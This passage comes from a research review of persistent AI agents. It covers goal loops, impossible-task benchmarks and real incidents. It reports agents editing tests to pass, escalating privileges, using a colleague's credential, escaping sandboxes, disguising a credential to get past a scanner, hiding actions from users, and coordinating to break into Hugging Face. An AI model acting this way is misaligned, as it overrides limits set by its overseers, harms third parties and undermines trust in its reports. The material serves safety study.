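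OpenAI still recommends persistence prompts, but now ties them to the task's scope. One prompt in its current guidance, *Using GPT-6.2*, instructs the model to take the next step itself instead of suggesting it to the user, if the step is authorised and within scope. The model should stop to ask if the scope changes significantly, if it is "concretely blocked", if the user has a decision to make, or before an irreversible or destructive action. A second prompt, for work that needs more persistence, also refers to scope and authorised steps but omits the clause about being blocked. A developer who used only the second prompt would tell the model to persist until the result "fully satisfies the user's goal" without telling it what to do if no authorised step could achieve that.

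### How a goal loop works

A model can still end its turn, the work it does between receiving a message and giving its final answer, whatever the prompt says. In a goal loop, the harness then starts another turn. Suppose the man in the gym case had used Claude Code's goal loop and set the goal "I have a confirmed place in Thursday's class". According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code would start the first turn at once, with the goal as the instruction. The agent finds that the class is full, tells the man and ends its turn. Claude Code then sends the goal and the conversation so far to a second, usually smaller model, which returns one of three verdicts with a short reason.

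If the verdict is "not yet met", the agent starts another turn with the reason as guidance, which here might be that no booking confirmation has appeared. If the verdict is "met", Claude Code clears the goal and returns control to the user. If it is "impossible", Claude Code clears the goal and records it as failed.

Someone may cancel, so it is possible to get into a full class, and the second model would have good reason to send the agent back. An honest report that the class is full would have ended an ordinary run, but in the loop it leads to another turn. As Anthropic describes it, the "impossible" verdict depends on whether the condition can ever hold, not on whether the agent could bring it about by permitted means. A goal the agent can reach only by overreaching could therefore count as possible.

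The second model doesn't run commands or open files, so it depends on what the agent has shown in the conversation. Anthropic advises users to ask for proof, such as test results, and to state what must not change along the way. Users can also add a clause such as "stop after 20 turns". A goal gives the agent no new permissions, and tool calls that require the user's approval still require it during the loop.

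In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the model doing the work also decides whether it has reached the goal. According to OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex*, the model must check the goal against concrete evidence before marking it complete. Codex starts another turn if the goal is still active when a turn ends, no other work or user message is waiting, and the budget allows it. In *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, Willison (2026) observed that the feature seemed to consist mainly of prompts that Codex inserts at the end of a turn, so it works much like an automatic version of the persistence prompts above.

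*OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析*, 60ke's study of the program's source code, reproduces the message that sends the agent back to work. It tells the model to keep the full objective intact, not to redefine success as something easier, and to treat completion as unproven until it has checked. The model may mark the goal as blocked only after the same obstacle has recurred for at least three consecutive turns.

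That rule makes sense for accidental obstacles, which often go away or can be avoided with another method. If the obstacle is a deliberate limit, the agent gets at least two extra turns, each with room for many tool calls, in which it might look for a way around the limit. Users can reduce this risk by how they write the goal. OpenAI recommends naming the files, tools and data the agent may use, and saying when it should stop because no defensible path remains within those limits.

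Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, has a loop modelled on the one in Codex but with a separate judge. Nous Research's *Persistent Goals (/goal)* describes the judge as a model that reads the goal and the end of the agent's latest answer. If the agent explains that the goal is impossible, out of scope or in need of the user's input, the judge should return "blocked", and Hermes pauses and gives the user the reason. This covers a lack of permission as well as impossibility, but it relies on the agent to raise the problem. If the judge fails, Hermes continues, but by default it pauses after 20 turns.

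Jha and colleagues recorded a run in which a goal loop overrode an agent's good decision to stop. The agent, Claude Code running the model Claude Opus 4.8, had to analyse a data file that did not exist, at a web address that returned an error. It concluded that something was blocking its access to the site, so it stopped and wrote down its findings. The goal loop then made it continue, and it obtained network access that bypassed the block. It also saved instructions for doing so in notes that later agents could read. A single run cannot show how often this happens. That requires comparing runs with and without the loop, and the next section covers one such comparison.

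### Tests with impossible tasks

Researchers can measure whether agents stop when they should by giving them tasks that have no permitted solution. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took short, self-contained coding problems from LiveCodeBench and bugs in real projects from SWE-bench, then altered the tests to contradict the written task descriptions. In the "one-off" version, they changed the result that one test expected. In the "conflicting" version, they added a test that demanded a different result from an existing one. They told agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent could pass only by breaking those instructions, so its pass rate measured how often it cheated.

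GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Agents cheated by, for example, editing the tests or writing code that gave special answers to them, which is overreach but not acquisition of resources or authority.

Zhong and colleagues then varied the prompt and the number of attempts. On conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loose prompt and 1% of the time when the prompt told it to stop and explain any flawed test. On conflicting SWE-bench tasks, stricter wording only reduced its cheating rate from 66% to 54%. When agents could submit several times and saw which tests had failed, their average success on unaltered SWE-bench tasks rose from 80% to 83%, but cheating on the conflicting versions also rose, from 33% to 38%.

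Apart from hiding the tests, the change that reduced cheating most on SWE-bench was letting agents end a run by flagging the task for a human. In the main experiment, the harness made agents complete a fixed number of turns, even though the prompt told them to stop if a test was wrong. When Zhong and colleagues added the option to flag the task and stop, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and that of o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. These comparisons used models that were already trained, so they show the effect of prompts and harnesses but not how much of the cheating came from training.

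Newer models still have trouble recognising impossible tasks. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) recorded which tools several models used to complete tasks, then removed the tools that every successful run had needed. This produced 1,036 tasks, and over 94% of a hand-checked sample were impossible with the remaining tools. They asked nine models to judge each task before starting it and to reply "STOP" if a necessary tool was missing. GPT-5.5 wrongly went ahead on 23.5% of the tasks and the worst model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 73.9%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly went ahead on 54.6%, although it had the highest success rate on the original tasks.

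A model that goes ahead may simply waste effort and fail, so going ahead is not in itself overreach. Agents also discover many obstacles only after they have started. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) therefore includes "trap" tasks, in which the input looks usable but hides a problem that the agent discovers while working. The correct response is to stop then and report the problem.

*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026), a student project at Uppsala University, comes closer to the acquisition problem because the missing item was often behind a restriction. Matter asked agents to set up software that needed a package they could not legitimately obtain, for example because it was on a private server and they had no credentials. With one harness, SetupX, the agent wrote a fake replacement in all 16 runs when no rule forbade it, and in 15 of 24 runs when the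 prompt forbade it. In another test, which required a secret key, the agent searched for the key and tried to guess it, then made one up and changed the test to match.

SetupX and the other harness, Repo2Run, recorded most of the fake setups as successes, even though SetupX uses separate agents to look for faults. If a developer used those verdicts as training rewards, the training would reinforce the faking, as in the worked example where the grader misses most of the overreach.

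The samples are small, but Matter's most effective remedy resembles the one in *ImpossibleBench*. In a simple agent that Matter built for the purpose, a direct rule combined with a clear way to stop and report the problem eliminated faking in all 16 runs. In Repo2Run, the same remedy worked only after Matter also replaced the prompt with one that put less emphasis on passing tests. Giving agents a way to stop has a small drawback, because they sometimes use it too early. *Harness as a Language* estimates that agents in the AppWorld tests lost about 1% of tasks by declaring failure before doing any substantial work.

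## What agents do when a task is blocked: the experiments

An agent that keeps going after it hits an obstacle might search the web, email a stranger or take administrator rights. Jha and colleagues measured how often agents do such things when errors block ordinary tasks. Their tests involved no attacker, and the errors were ones that any computer user meets. They used the term "accidental meltdown" for unsafe or harmful behaviour by an agent in response to such an error.

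### Harmless errors in simple tasks

They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic in five harnesses, on isolated machines that simulated the errors. An AI model then read the record of each run, looked for thirteen kinds of behaviour and rated each instance as low, medium or high severity. In 1,297 of the 2,000 runs with an error (64.9%), it found at least one behaviour of medium or high severity. The rate depended heavily on the error:

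| What went wrong | What the user had asked for | Runs | Runs with a medium- or high-severity behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website refused further requests for now | Analyse an online data file | 180 | 91.7% |
| File needed administrator rights | Report one value from the file | 180 | 89.4% |
| File did not exist | Summarise the file | 180 | 80.6% |
| Agent lacked permission to open the file | Summarise the file | 180 | 80.0% |
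| Web address led nowhere | Analyse an online data file | 840 | 69.5% |
| Page loaded only in part | Report two details from the page | 180 | 14.4% |
| Software package was missing | Run a script and say whether it worked | 180 | 10.6% |

The table leaves out 80 runs from a pilot study with Claude Code.

The requests may explain the two low rates. When a package was missing, the user had asked whether a step in a script had worked, so "no, it failed" was a complete answer. When a page loaded only in part, the agent could still report the part that loaded. In the other five scenarios, an honest report of the error gave the user nothing they had asked for. This fits the retry model, in which an agent stops sooner if reporting a failure is worth something to it.

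The agents almost never misbehaved in runs without errors. In 406 successful error-free runs, the labelling model found only three such behaviours, two of low severity and one of medium severity. Jha and colleagues also had human experts label some of the behaviours, and the experts agreed with the model on 96.5% of behaviour labels and 89.2% of severity ratings. A second AI model agreed with the first less often, giving the same answer on whether a run contained a meltdown in 82% of 150 cases. The 64.9% figure is therefore somewhat uncertain, but labelling mistakes on that scale could not explain the gap between runs with and without an error.

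The agents disclosed only about half of the medium- and high-severity behaviours in their final reports, so users often would not have known what had happened. Even among the behaviours they had carried out successfully, the agents left out 41%, so abandoned plans do not explain the omissions.

### How much of it was acquisition

Much of the flagged behaviour did not give the agent access or resources that anyone had withheld. Jha and colleagues break down the cases for GPT-5, the model they tested most, in four harnesses. The most common behaviour, with 192 cases, was contacting an outsider or preparing to, for example by writing to a website's owner to ask for a missing file. The email tool was simulated, so these messages reached no one. Broad searches of public websites came next, with 176 cases. There were also 110 false or unsupported claims, such as saying that a file did not exist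 without having established this.

Three categories come closest to acquisition: seeking or using elevated rights on the machine (66 cases), getting around limits on website access (65) and loosening permissions on protected files (13). Together they make up about 13% of the roughly 1,100 behaviours in the breakdown. Data is also a resource, and including the 93 cases in which agents read local files unrelated to the task raises the share to about a fifth.

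Acquisition was much more common when the obstacle was a lack of permission. In the two scenarios where the agent's account could not open a file, GPT-5 sought or used elevated rights in 66 of 144 runs. In some of these runs, the agent only checked whether it could get such rights, which was enough for a medium rating. The rate again differed greatly between harnesses, with 30 of 36 runs in Microsoft's Magentic-One and 8 of 36 in the HAL Generalist Agent.

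In one run with GPT-5.4, the user asked for a single value from a protected file and said a one-line answer would be fine. The agent tried to open the file, failed, and then checked the file's permissions and saw that only an administrator could read it. It could have reported this in one line, but it searched the rest of the machine instead and discovered that it could act as an administrator. It then looked through the machine's settings, where it found a copy of the value along with the secret key to the researchers' own OpenAI account, which had nothing to do with the task. Its final answer contained only the value. Because the agent never opened the protected file, nobody could have detected the problem from a log of who had read that file.

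An agent can cause trouble even when it acquires only public material. While Jha and colleagues were setting up the study, an agent running GPT-5.2 failed to find a text file on a researcher's website, so it downloaded every text file in the researcher's public code repositories. One of them was a well-known set of AI safety test questions, which included requests for instructions on making a bioweapon. OpenAI's systems flagged and blocked the account the agent was using, and the matter eventually reached the university's administration and campus security.

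Among the OpenAI models, five of the thirteen behaviours, including getting round limits on website access, became steadily more common in newer and larger models. This trend is tentative because Jha and colleagues ran fewer tests on the models other than GPT-5, but it makes sense that a more skilled agent finds more ways past an obstacle. Giving GPT-5 more time to reason did not reduce meltdowns.

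### Obstacles in real coding sessions

Models sometimes recognise that they are in a test and behave differently, and a machine that contains little besides one locked file may look like a test. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, therefore took 100 real sessions between programmers and Claude Code from a public dataset and cut each one off at a natural break. An AI model called the auditor then continued the session, playing both the programmer and the computer, while the agent under test took over from Claude. They ran each session with three models in three situations, for a total of 900 audits. A judge model rated the continued sessions about as realistic as the originals, and no agent concluded outright that it was in a test.

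In one of the two situations that contained an obstacle, the programmer asked for a change to a file that turned out to be read-only. The agents tried to remove the protection or make the change another way in 87% to 94% of audits, depending on the model. They tended to describe the protection as a fault to fix. In one audit, GPT-5.6 Terra correctly recognised that the protection was deliberate, but removed it anyway and carried on without telling the programmer.

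In the other situation, the programmer asked the agent to submit finished work for review, but the hosting service rejected the programmer's credential. A colleague's valid credential was in a nearby file with the colleague's name on it. The agents used it, or set it up for use, in only 1% to 6% of audits. In one of these, DeepSeek V4 Pro reasoned that switching accounts might be risky, then switched and submitted the work under the colleague's name. When the programmer objected, it used the colleague's account again to withdraw the submission.

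The agents were apparently far more reluctant to borrow a person's identity than to change a setting on a file, though the gap is partly because some never came across the colleague's credential. The auditor did not push them towards it. The rate among agents that found the credential must therefore be higher than 1 to 6 in 100, but Lim and Neo do not report how much higher.

The rates also depend on an AI judge, which could mark close cases as a "tough call". Lim and Neo had a person check 30 audits, including borderline ones, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The person agreed with the judge on all ten credential cases and on eight of the ten locked-file cases, and could not decide the other two. This makes a badly mistaken judge unlikely, but ten cases are too few to distinguish a true rate of 87% from one of 80%. Another concern is that the auditor and the judge were both DeepSeek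 V4 Flash, which comes from the same developer as one of the models tested. With 100 audits per model, the difference between 1 and 6 uses of the credential could easily be chance.

### Workarounds that users may want

The high rates in both studies may partly measure helpfulness. A programmer who asks for a change to a file presumably wants it made, and if the file is read-only because of a forgotten setting, many programmers would be glad if the agent fixed the setting and made the change.

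Lim and Neo tested this by repeating the locked-file audits with an added project rule that nobody may edit read-only files or change their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped getting round the lock altogether. So in most of the original audits, these two models had probably taken the error for an accident, as the programmer might have. Kimi K3 still got round the lock in 13 of 100 audits. In one of them it called the rule "a hard constraint from the project" and concluded that it needed to work around it.

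The objection also applies to some of the results in *Agent Meltdowns*. The test machines let the agent's account act as an administrator without a password, and a user who set up a machine that way might well expect an agent to use that access. The definitions are also broad enough that an agent could receive a medium or high rating for advising the user to loosen a file's permissions or rerun the agent with more rights. GPT-5 gave such advice 64 times in the two permission scenarios. But this advice leaves the decision to the user, and Lim and Neo's judge counts providing the necessary commands as correct behaviour. The 64.9% figure therefore doesn't measure the share of runs that would have upset a user.

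But a user who would welcome a workaround still needs to know about it, and the agents often said nothing. The user's wishes also aren't enough to justify a workaround that harms someone else. The programmer may have been happy to see the work submitted, but only the colleague could agree to have their name used.

### Whether persistence causes overreach

In *Agent Meltdowns*, errors made runs two to three times as long, and runs with a meltdown were longer on average than other runs with an error. Persistence may make agents more willing to overreach, or longer runs may just give them more opportunities to do so. OpenAI describes the second effect in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), writing that persistence gives long-running models "more opportunities to take unwanted actions". Overreaching could also be what makes the runs longer, since a workaround takes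 extra steps.

Jha and colleagues counted 66.8 harmful steps per 1,000 in runs with errors, about 160 times the 0.41 per 1,000 in successful runs without them. Run length cannot explain this difference in rates. If every step carried the same risk, a run three times as long would contain about three times as many harmful steps, but the rate per step would be the same. So agents act differently after an error. This does not show that persistence is responsible, because all of these agents were persistent to some degree. To test that, researchers have to vary persistence while keeping the obstacle the same.

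Jha and colleagues compared agents with and without the goal loop only in their pilot study, which used the model Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. The agents faced four of the seven errors, in 40 runs with the loop and 40 without. The runs with the loop contained 52 medium- or high-severity behaviours, of which the agents carried out 35. The runs without it contained 39, of which they carried out 26. There were therefore about a third more of these behaviours in the runs with the loop, but the agents carried out two-thirds of them in both cases.

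The pilot is weak evidence on its own. Jha and colleagues counted behaviours, and a single run can contain several, so a few bad runs could account for the difference. They report no significance test for the difference and cannot separate the effect of the pressure to continue from the effect of the extra turns that the loop provides.

*Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) made a clearer comparison, using four models and three office tasks that an agent could not complete without breaking a documented rule. In one task, the user asked the agent to release a new version of a program, but the release manager had not yet approved it. The agent could finish only by approving the release itself or disabling the check, and either would amount to taking the manager's authority. In half of the runs compared, the user also told the agent not to stop until the task was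 fully done, and the harness sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early.

These additions doubled the share of runs in which agents broke a rule, from 56 of 192 (29.2%) to 112 of 192 (58.3%). All four models broke rules more often, and the one commercial model among them went from 0 to 13 of 48 runs. The difference is far too large to be due to chance. But the experiment covered only three tasks, and the harness already encouraged agents to finish, so the comparison was between strong and weaker pressure.

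*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test by the same team, with 97 scenarios set in seven simulated organisations that had staff lists, internal documents and chat. In each scenario, fully completing the user's request meant overriding someone else's authority, such as an approver's signature or a customer's consent. Twelve open models attempted every task with and without pressure to continue, which again consisted of instructions to finish and up to six reminders. When an internal document stated the rule protecting that authority, the pressure raised the violation rate from 32.2% to 43.6%. When the user stated the same rule in the request, the rate was much lower but still rose under pressure, from 4.7% to 8.5%.

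Few of these violations happened because the agent didn't know the rule. In 98.3% of the document cases under pressure, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before it first used one of the organisation's tools. In 87 of a sample of 98 such violations, the agent wrote the rule down in its reasoning before breaking it. It usually gave the user's goal as its reason. Pressure raised the violation rate most, by 22 percentage points, in scenarios where the agent could use an emergency procedure to skip an approval or review, which is also the category most like acquisition. It raised the rate by only about three points in scenarios about sending data outside the organisation, an increase that could be due to chance.

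*Unfinished-Bench* also contains the best evidence on whether extra opportunities to overreach are enough to cause it. Agents had more opportunities under pressure, as the median number of tool calls per run rose from 22 to 41. But in half of the tasks where an agent broke a rule only under pressure, it did so before any reminder, when only the initial instructions had told it to finish. In a separate control, the harness sent agents a bare notice when they stopped, without telling them to continue. This gave them extra turns but made no significant difference to violations in 23 of 24 comparisons.

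The instruction to continue therefore seems to matter more than the extra turns. However, an agent that receives a bare notice may just stop again, so the control may have given agents fewer tool calls than the reminders did. Agents may also have taken instructions such as "don't leave it unfinished" as requests for exceptions. That would be a misreading, since the user had no power to grant any, but it would be a different failure from stubbornness. Only 4 of 91 sampled violations with a reminder involved an agent that took the reminder as the user's permission. The researchers did not report a similar check on the instruction in the original request.

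### What repeated failures do

Another way to study persistence is to vary how often an agent fails. In the retry model, each failure makes permitted methods look less promising and broader access more attractive. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, using 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offered six tools that could each do the job, three with narrow permissions and three with broader ones. When an agent tried a narrow tool, it met a temporary fault unrelated to permissions, such as a connection error.

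GPT-5.2 started with a broad tool in only 5 of 544 scenarios. It switched to one after trying a single narrow tool in 13 more, and after trying two in another 35. As a share of the scenarios remaining at each stage, the chance of choosing a broad tool rose from about 1% at the start to at least 2.4% after one narrow tool and 6.7% after two. Several other models showed a similar pattern. An agent that chose a broad tool used more authority than it needed, without taking anything it hadn't been offered. But failures that gave no sign of a permissions problem still made the agent more likely to use broader permissions.

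Repeated failures do not make every model more likely to skip a safety step. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would go ahead without a required safety step, such as a scan for sensitive information before an upload, after it failed. When the step was set to fail one, two or three times, DeepSeek V4 Pro skipped it in 7, 16 and 20 of 36 runs, respectively. Qwen Plus skipped it in 13, 10 and 11. In all 11 runs where Qwen Plus skipped the step with three failures planned, it did so after the first, so it never encountered the others. Repeated failure can lead an agent to drop a requirement it would otherwise respect, but it makes little difference to an agent that ignores the requirement after the first failure.

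*Knowing When to Stop*, a 2026 study of coding agents facing lasting obstacles, found that every unsafe request came after the agent had gathered enough evidence to conclude that it could not proceed. Unsafe requests largely disappeared once agents could formally report the obstacle and hand the task over. With that option, 29 runs still contained an unsafe request, 24 of them from Gemini 3.5 Flash. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) also reports that instructions to persist can override an agent's decision to stop.

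A user's replies can also affect how often agents break rules. In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, simulated users replied to the agents while the pressure to finish remained. When the user said "I trust you. Keep going", the three open models broke rules in 65.3% of runs, about as often as when they worked alone (68.8%). When the user asked after each step whether the agent was confident in what it had done, and why, the models broke rules in 41.7% of runs, close to the rate without the added pressure. These users never mentioned the rules or suggested that anything was wrong. Telling agents to note the basis for each decision also reduced rule-breaking on average, though it made no difference to one of the three models that received the instruction.

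Persistence is neither necessary nor sufficient for overreach. The agents that Qu and colleagues tested sometimes exceeded their scope when nothing blocked them. In *Unfinished-Bench*, under the same pressure to finish, GLM 5.3 broke documented rules in 1.0% of tasks and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%. The pressure raised the violation rate in most models, but its average effect was far smaller than the differences between models.

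## Incidents with long-running agents

In those experiments, researchers chose the obstacle and decided in advance what the agent should do about it. Agents have also overreached during training, routine evaluations and ordinary work, when nobody was testing for it. Most accounts of these incidents come from the organisation that ran the agent, and few include a comparison group. But the agents often worked for hours or days and could reach real networks and people, which few experiments allow.

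### Two early cases

Two cases from 2024 are dated, since they involved models much weaker than today's. OpenAI's system card for o1, the safety report published with the model, described a hacking exercise in which the target failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model found it could reach the system running the exercise, which someone had left exposed by mistake, and used that access to get the answer. OpenAI noticed this in its own testing and regarded the behaviour as harmless and close to ordinary troubleshooting. But it also linked the case to instrumental convergence, because the model had gathered more access once the intended route proved impossible.

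In the other case, the obstacle was a time limit. *The AI Scientist* (2024) presented a system, developed at the Tokyo company Sakana AI, that runs machine-learning experiments and writes papers about them. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) recount in *AI Finds A Way* that when the system ran into time limits written into its own scripts, it changed the scripts to try to get more time instead of making the experiments faster. Whether this was a breach or just a badly placed limit is debatable. Permission to edit an experiment hardly implies permission to extend its deadline, but an agent can change any limit written into a file it can edit.

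### Cryptocurrency mining during training

*Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on an agent model called ROME, describes how the model diverted graphics processors from its own training to mine cryptocurrency. On one occasion, the model also opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud server to an outside machine. Alibaba Cloud's firewall had flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal networks and traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining. The team training the model first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside attacker. When the violations recurred over several runs, the team compared the times of the alerts with its training records and found that they coincided with episodes in which the model was running code.

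The mining was acquisition, because the model used computing power for a purpose nobody had authorised, but it is a poor example of acquisition driven by persistence. The technical report mentions no obstacle that the mining would have overcome, and states that the tasks neither requested nor required it. The team called these actions "instrumental side effects" of training the model to use tools, and Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connected the case with warnings about convergent instrumental goals. However, the team did not identify any other goal that the mining served, or report how much the model mined.

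The mining may instead have been a by-product of the training method, which rewarded only outcomes. Such rewards reinforce everything an agent does in a successful run, so a model that happened to start mining in a few successful runs could learn to mine without having any use for money. The team did not test this or any other explanation, so the cause of the mining remains unknown.

### OpenAI's long-running model

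The role of persistence is much clearer in OpenAI's account, published on 20 July 2026, of an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. The model had recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous claim in geometry. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach. When earlier models reached those limits, they would stop and return to the user. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

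In one case, OpenAI had the model work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a real improvement. OpenAI had instructed it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The sandbox blocked access to GitHub, so the model spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and submitted the result. Earlier models had found no such weakness and given up on that part of the task.

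The conflicting instructions might explain why the model tried to publish on GitHub at all, but OpenAI's instruction took priority. OpenAI was the principal and had limited the model to Slack, while the contest's rules were only text that the model read while working. The blocked connection was a further sign that the model should not publish, and if it was still unsure, it could have asked. The conflict therefore does little to excuse the hour the model spent looking for a way out.

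The model obtained access to the outside world, and OpenAI could not fully reverse the result. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six successive record-breaking entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the contest. This seems to have harmed no one and arguably helped the contest. But an agent that published a trade secret or someone's medical records in the same way would cause harm that nobody could undo.

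In another case, OpenAI asked the model to solve a problem that other systems had already solved, and the model tried to get their private solutions from the server that handled the evaluation. A scanner blocked its first attempt after detecting a login credential. The model disguised the credential and tried again, writing in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner. OpenAI does not say whether the model obtained the solutions.

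OpenAI paused the model, added safeguards and then restored limited access. It reported that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and that training them to remember better helped keep them within bounds. Mowshowitz doubts that forgetting was the main problem, and argues that the model put its goal ahead of its instructions and the user's clear intent. The disguised credential case supports his view, because the model explained how it was evading the scanner and so had not forgotten about it. Forgetting may still have contributed to the GitHub case, where the instruction to use only Slack could have come long before the model had a result to post. Mowshowitz also asks why the original monitoring caught the behaviour only after it had happened.

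OpenAI also replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved, to see what the new safeguards would catch. The safeguards missed some actions, all of which OpenAI rated low in severity. In one case, when a resource disappeared, the model logged in to other machines belonging to its user, and tried and failed to enter other employees' machines. OpenAI could find no good reason for this. In another, some processes on a machine were stuck, and the model tried to shut down every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out before it took effect.

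### Everyday work with GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI found a milder form of the same tendency in GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it released in July 2026. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI took records of its employees' sessions with coding agents, cut them off partway, and had both Sol and the previous model, GPT-5.5, continue from the same points. Another model simulated the results of their tool calls. An AI monitor rated each model's behaviour from 0 to 4. A rating of 3 means that a reasonable user would probably not have expected the behaviour and would strongly object to it, as with deleting cloud data without approval.

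Sol received this rating more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw a similar increase when it monitored Sol's real work inside the company. OpenAI says the absolute rates were low. It suspects that Sol's greater persistence caused part of the increase, and it observed that the problem could be worse when the prompt emphasised persistence. These findings agree with the experiments in which pressure to finish led agents to break more rules, but OpenAI did not separate the effect of persistence from the effects of other differences between the two models.

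In one example of acquisition from real use, a user had asked Sol to keep a data-processing job running, and the job could no longer read its files in the cloud. Sol searched the local machine for stored credentials, copied them to the machine that ran the job and restarted it. The user had not authorised Sol to look for credentials or move them. The user might have agreed if asked, but copying credentials to another machine creates a security risk that the user had no chance to consider.

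In another example, Sol overreached without acquiring anything. A user had authorised it to delete three virtual machines, which are simulated computers that run on a shared server. Sol could not find machines with those names where it looked, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working files. It stopped when the user objected, and acknowledged that some unsaved work might be lost. The failed search should have made Sol less confident that it had the right machines.

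### The Hugging Face intrusion

In the largest incident so far, hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could attack software. In each of the benchmark's 898 tasks, an agent had to turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack and retrieve a hidden piece of data to prove it had succeeded. OpenAI had disabled some of the models' usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately, with no internet access beyond an internal server for installing software.

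Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI states that none of its models had ever solved 198 of them. Agents with such tasks looked for ways to cheat, discovered that they could leave messages for one another on the software server, and then reached the internet from there. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, they used credentials that other people had accidentally exposed online, along with weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems, to run their own commands on 41 of its servers. They obtained further credentials, some internal data, four private code repositories and administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure.

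There had been signs of trouble for two months:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | During training, an agent needed files it could not reach for a spreadsheet task, and tried unsuccessfully to get internet access | Later found this in its records |
| 12–26 May | Agents left notes asking one another for files, and some gained internet access | A team noticed the messages and the forbidden access |
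| 26 June – 4 July | Agents testing on ExploitGym took control of the software server | Investigated an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5–7 July | Their activity had by then made the server unavailable | Took the server offline, made repairs and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and regained internet access | Did not yet know |
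| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Did not yet know |
| 19–20 July | Agents gained broad access to OpenAI's own research systems | Investigated a new alert and found the link to Hugging Face |

Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July. The team knew then that an AI agent was responsible but not whose model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The Decoder reported that the team had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its models were involved. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the early signs could have led it to respond sooner.

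The agents' motive is less clear than it first seemed. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first public account that the models had broken in to get solutions to the test. It then invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, to investigate. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of individual agents' work. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked.

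Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to produce the right answer to any task without solving it, so they no longer needed the solutions. But after reading the paper that introduced ExploitGym, they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained an answer and reject it if they had cheated. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers. Like Bostrom's paperclip maker, they were not sure that they had finished, so they still had a reason to seek more access.

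About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task and joined anyway. Some even risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. This is hard to explain if each agent was pursuing only its own success, though the agents may have expected to benefit from what the group learned.

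OpenAI's figures strongly suggest that blocked tasks contributed to the behaviour. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. The two effects are difficult to separate because an agent with an impossible task can keep working until it runs out of time.

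The evidence on persistence is less clear. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. GPT-5.6 Sol is about the same size, but Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, estimates in a summary of their report that Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. However, the models also differed in other ways. OpenAI had trained the internal model to work with other agents, and part of its training took place while agents were already using the earlier message board.

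OpenAI's review of its training records provides some of the direct evidence missing from the earlier studies of rewards. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post on a simulated social media site and make it show a particular time of last update, which the interface had no way to set. The agent searched its environment, gave itself administrator rights, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that agents probed their environment in this way increasingly often during one of the training runs that contributed to the internal model. One would expect this rise if training rewarded such successes, but it does not prove that the rewards caused it, because agents also find more to exploit as they become more capable.

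The investigation covered little outside the week from 7 to 13 July, the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators said that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI's technical report still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Some agents gave that as a reason, so the two reports differ mainly over which motive was most common.

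### The AI Security Institute's tests

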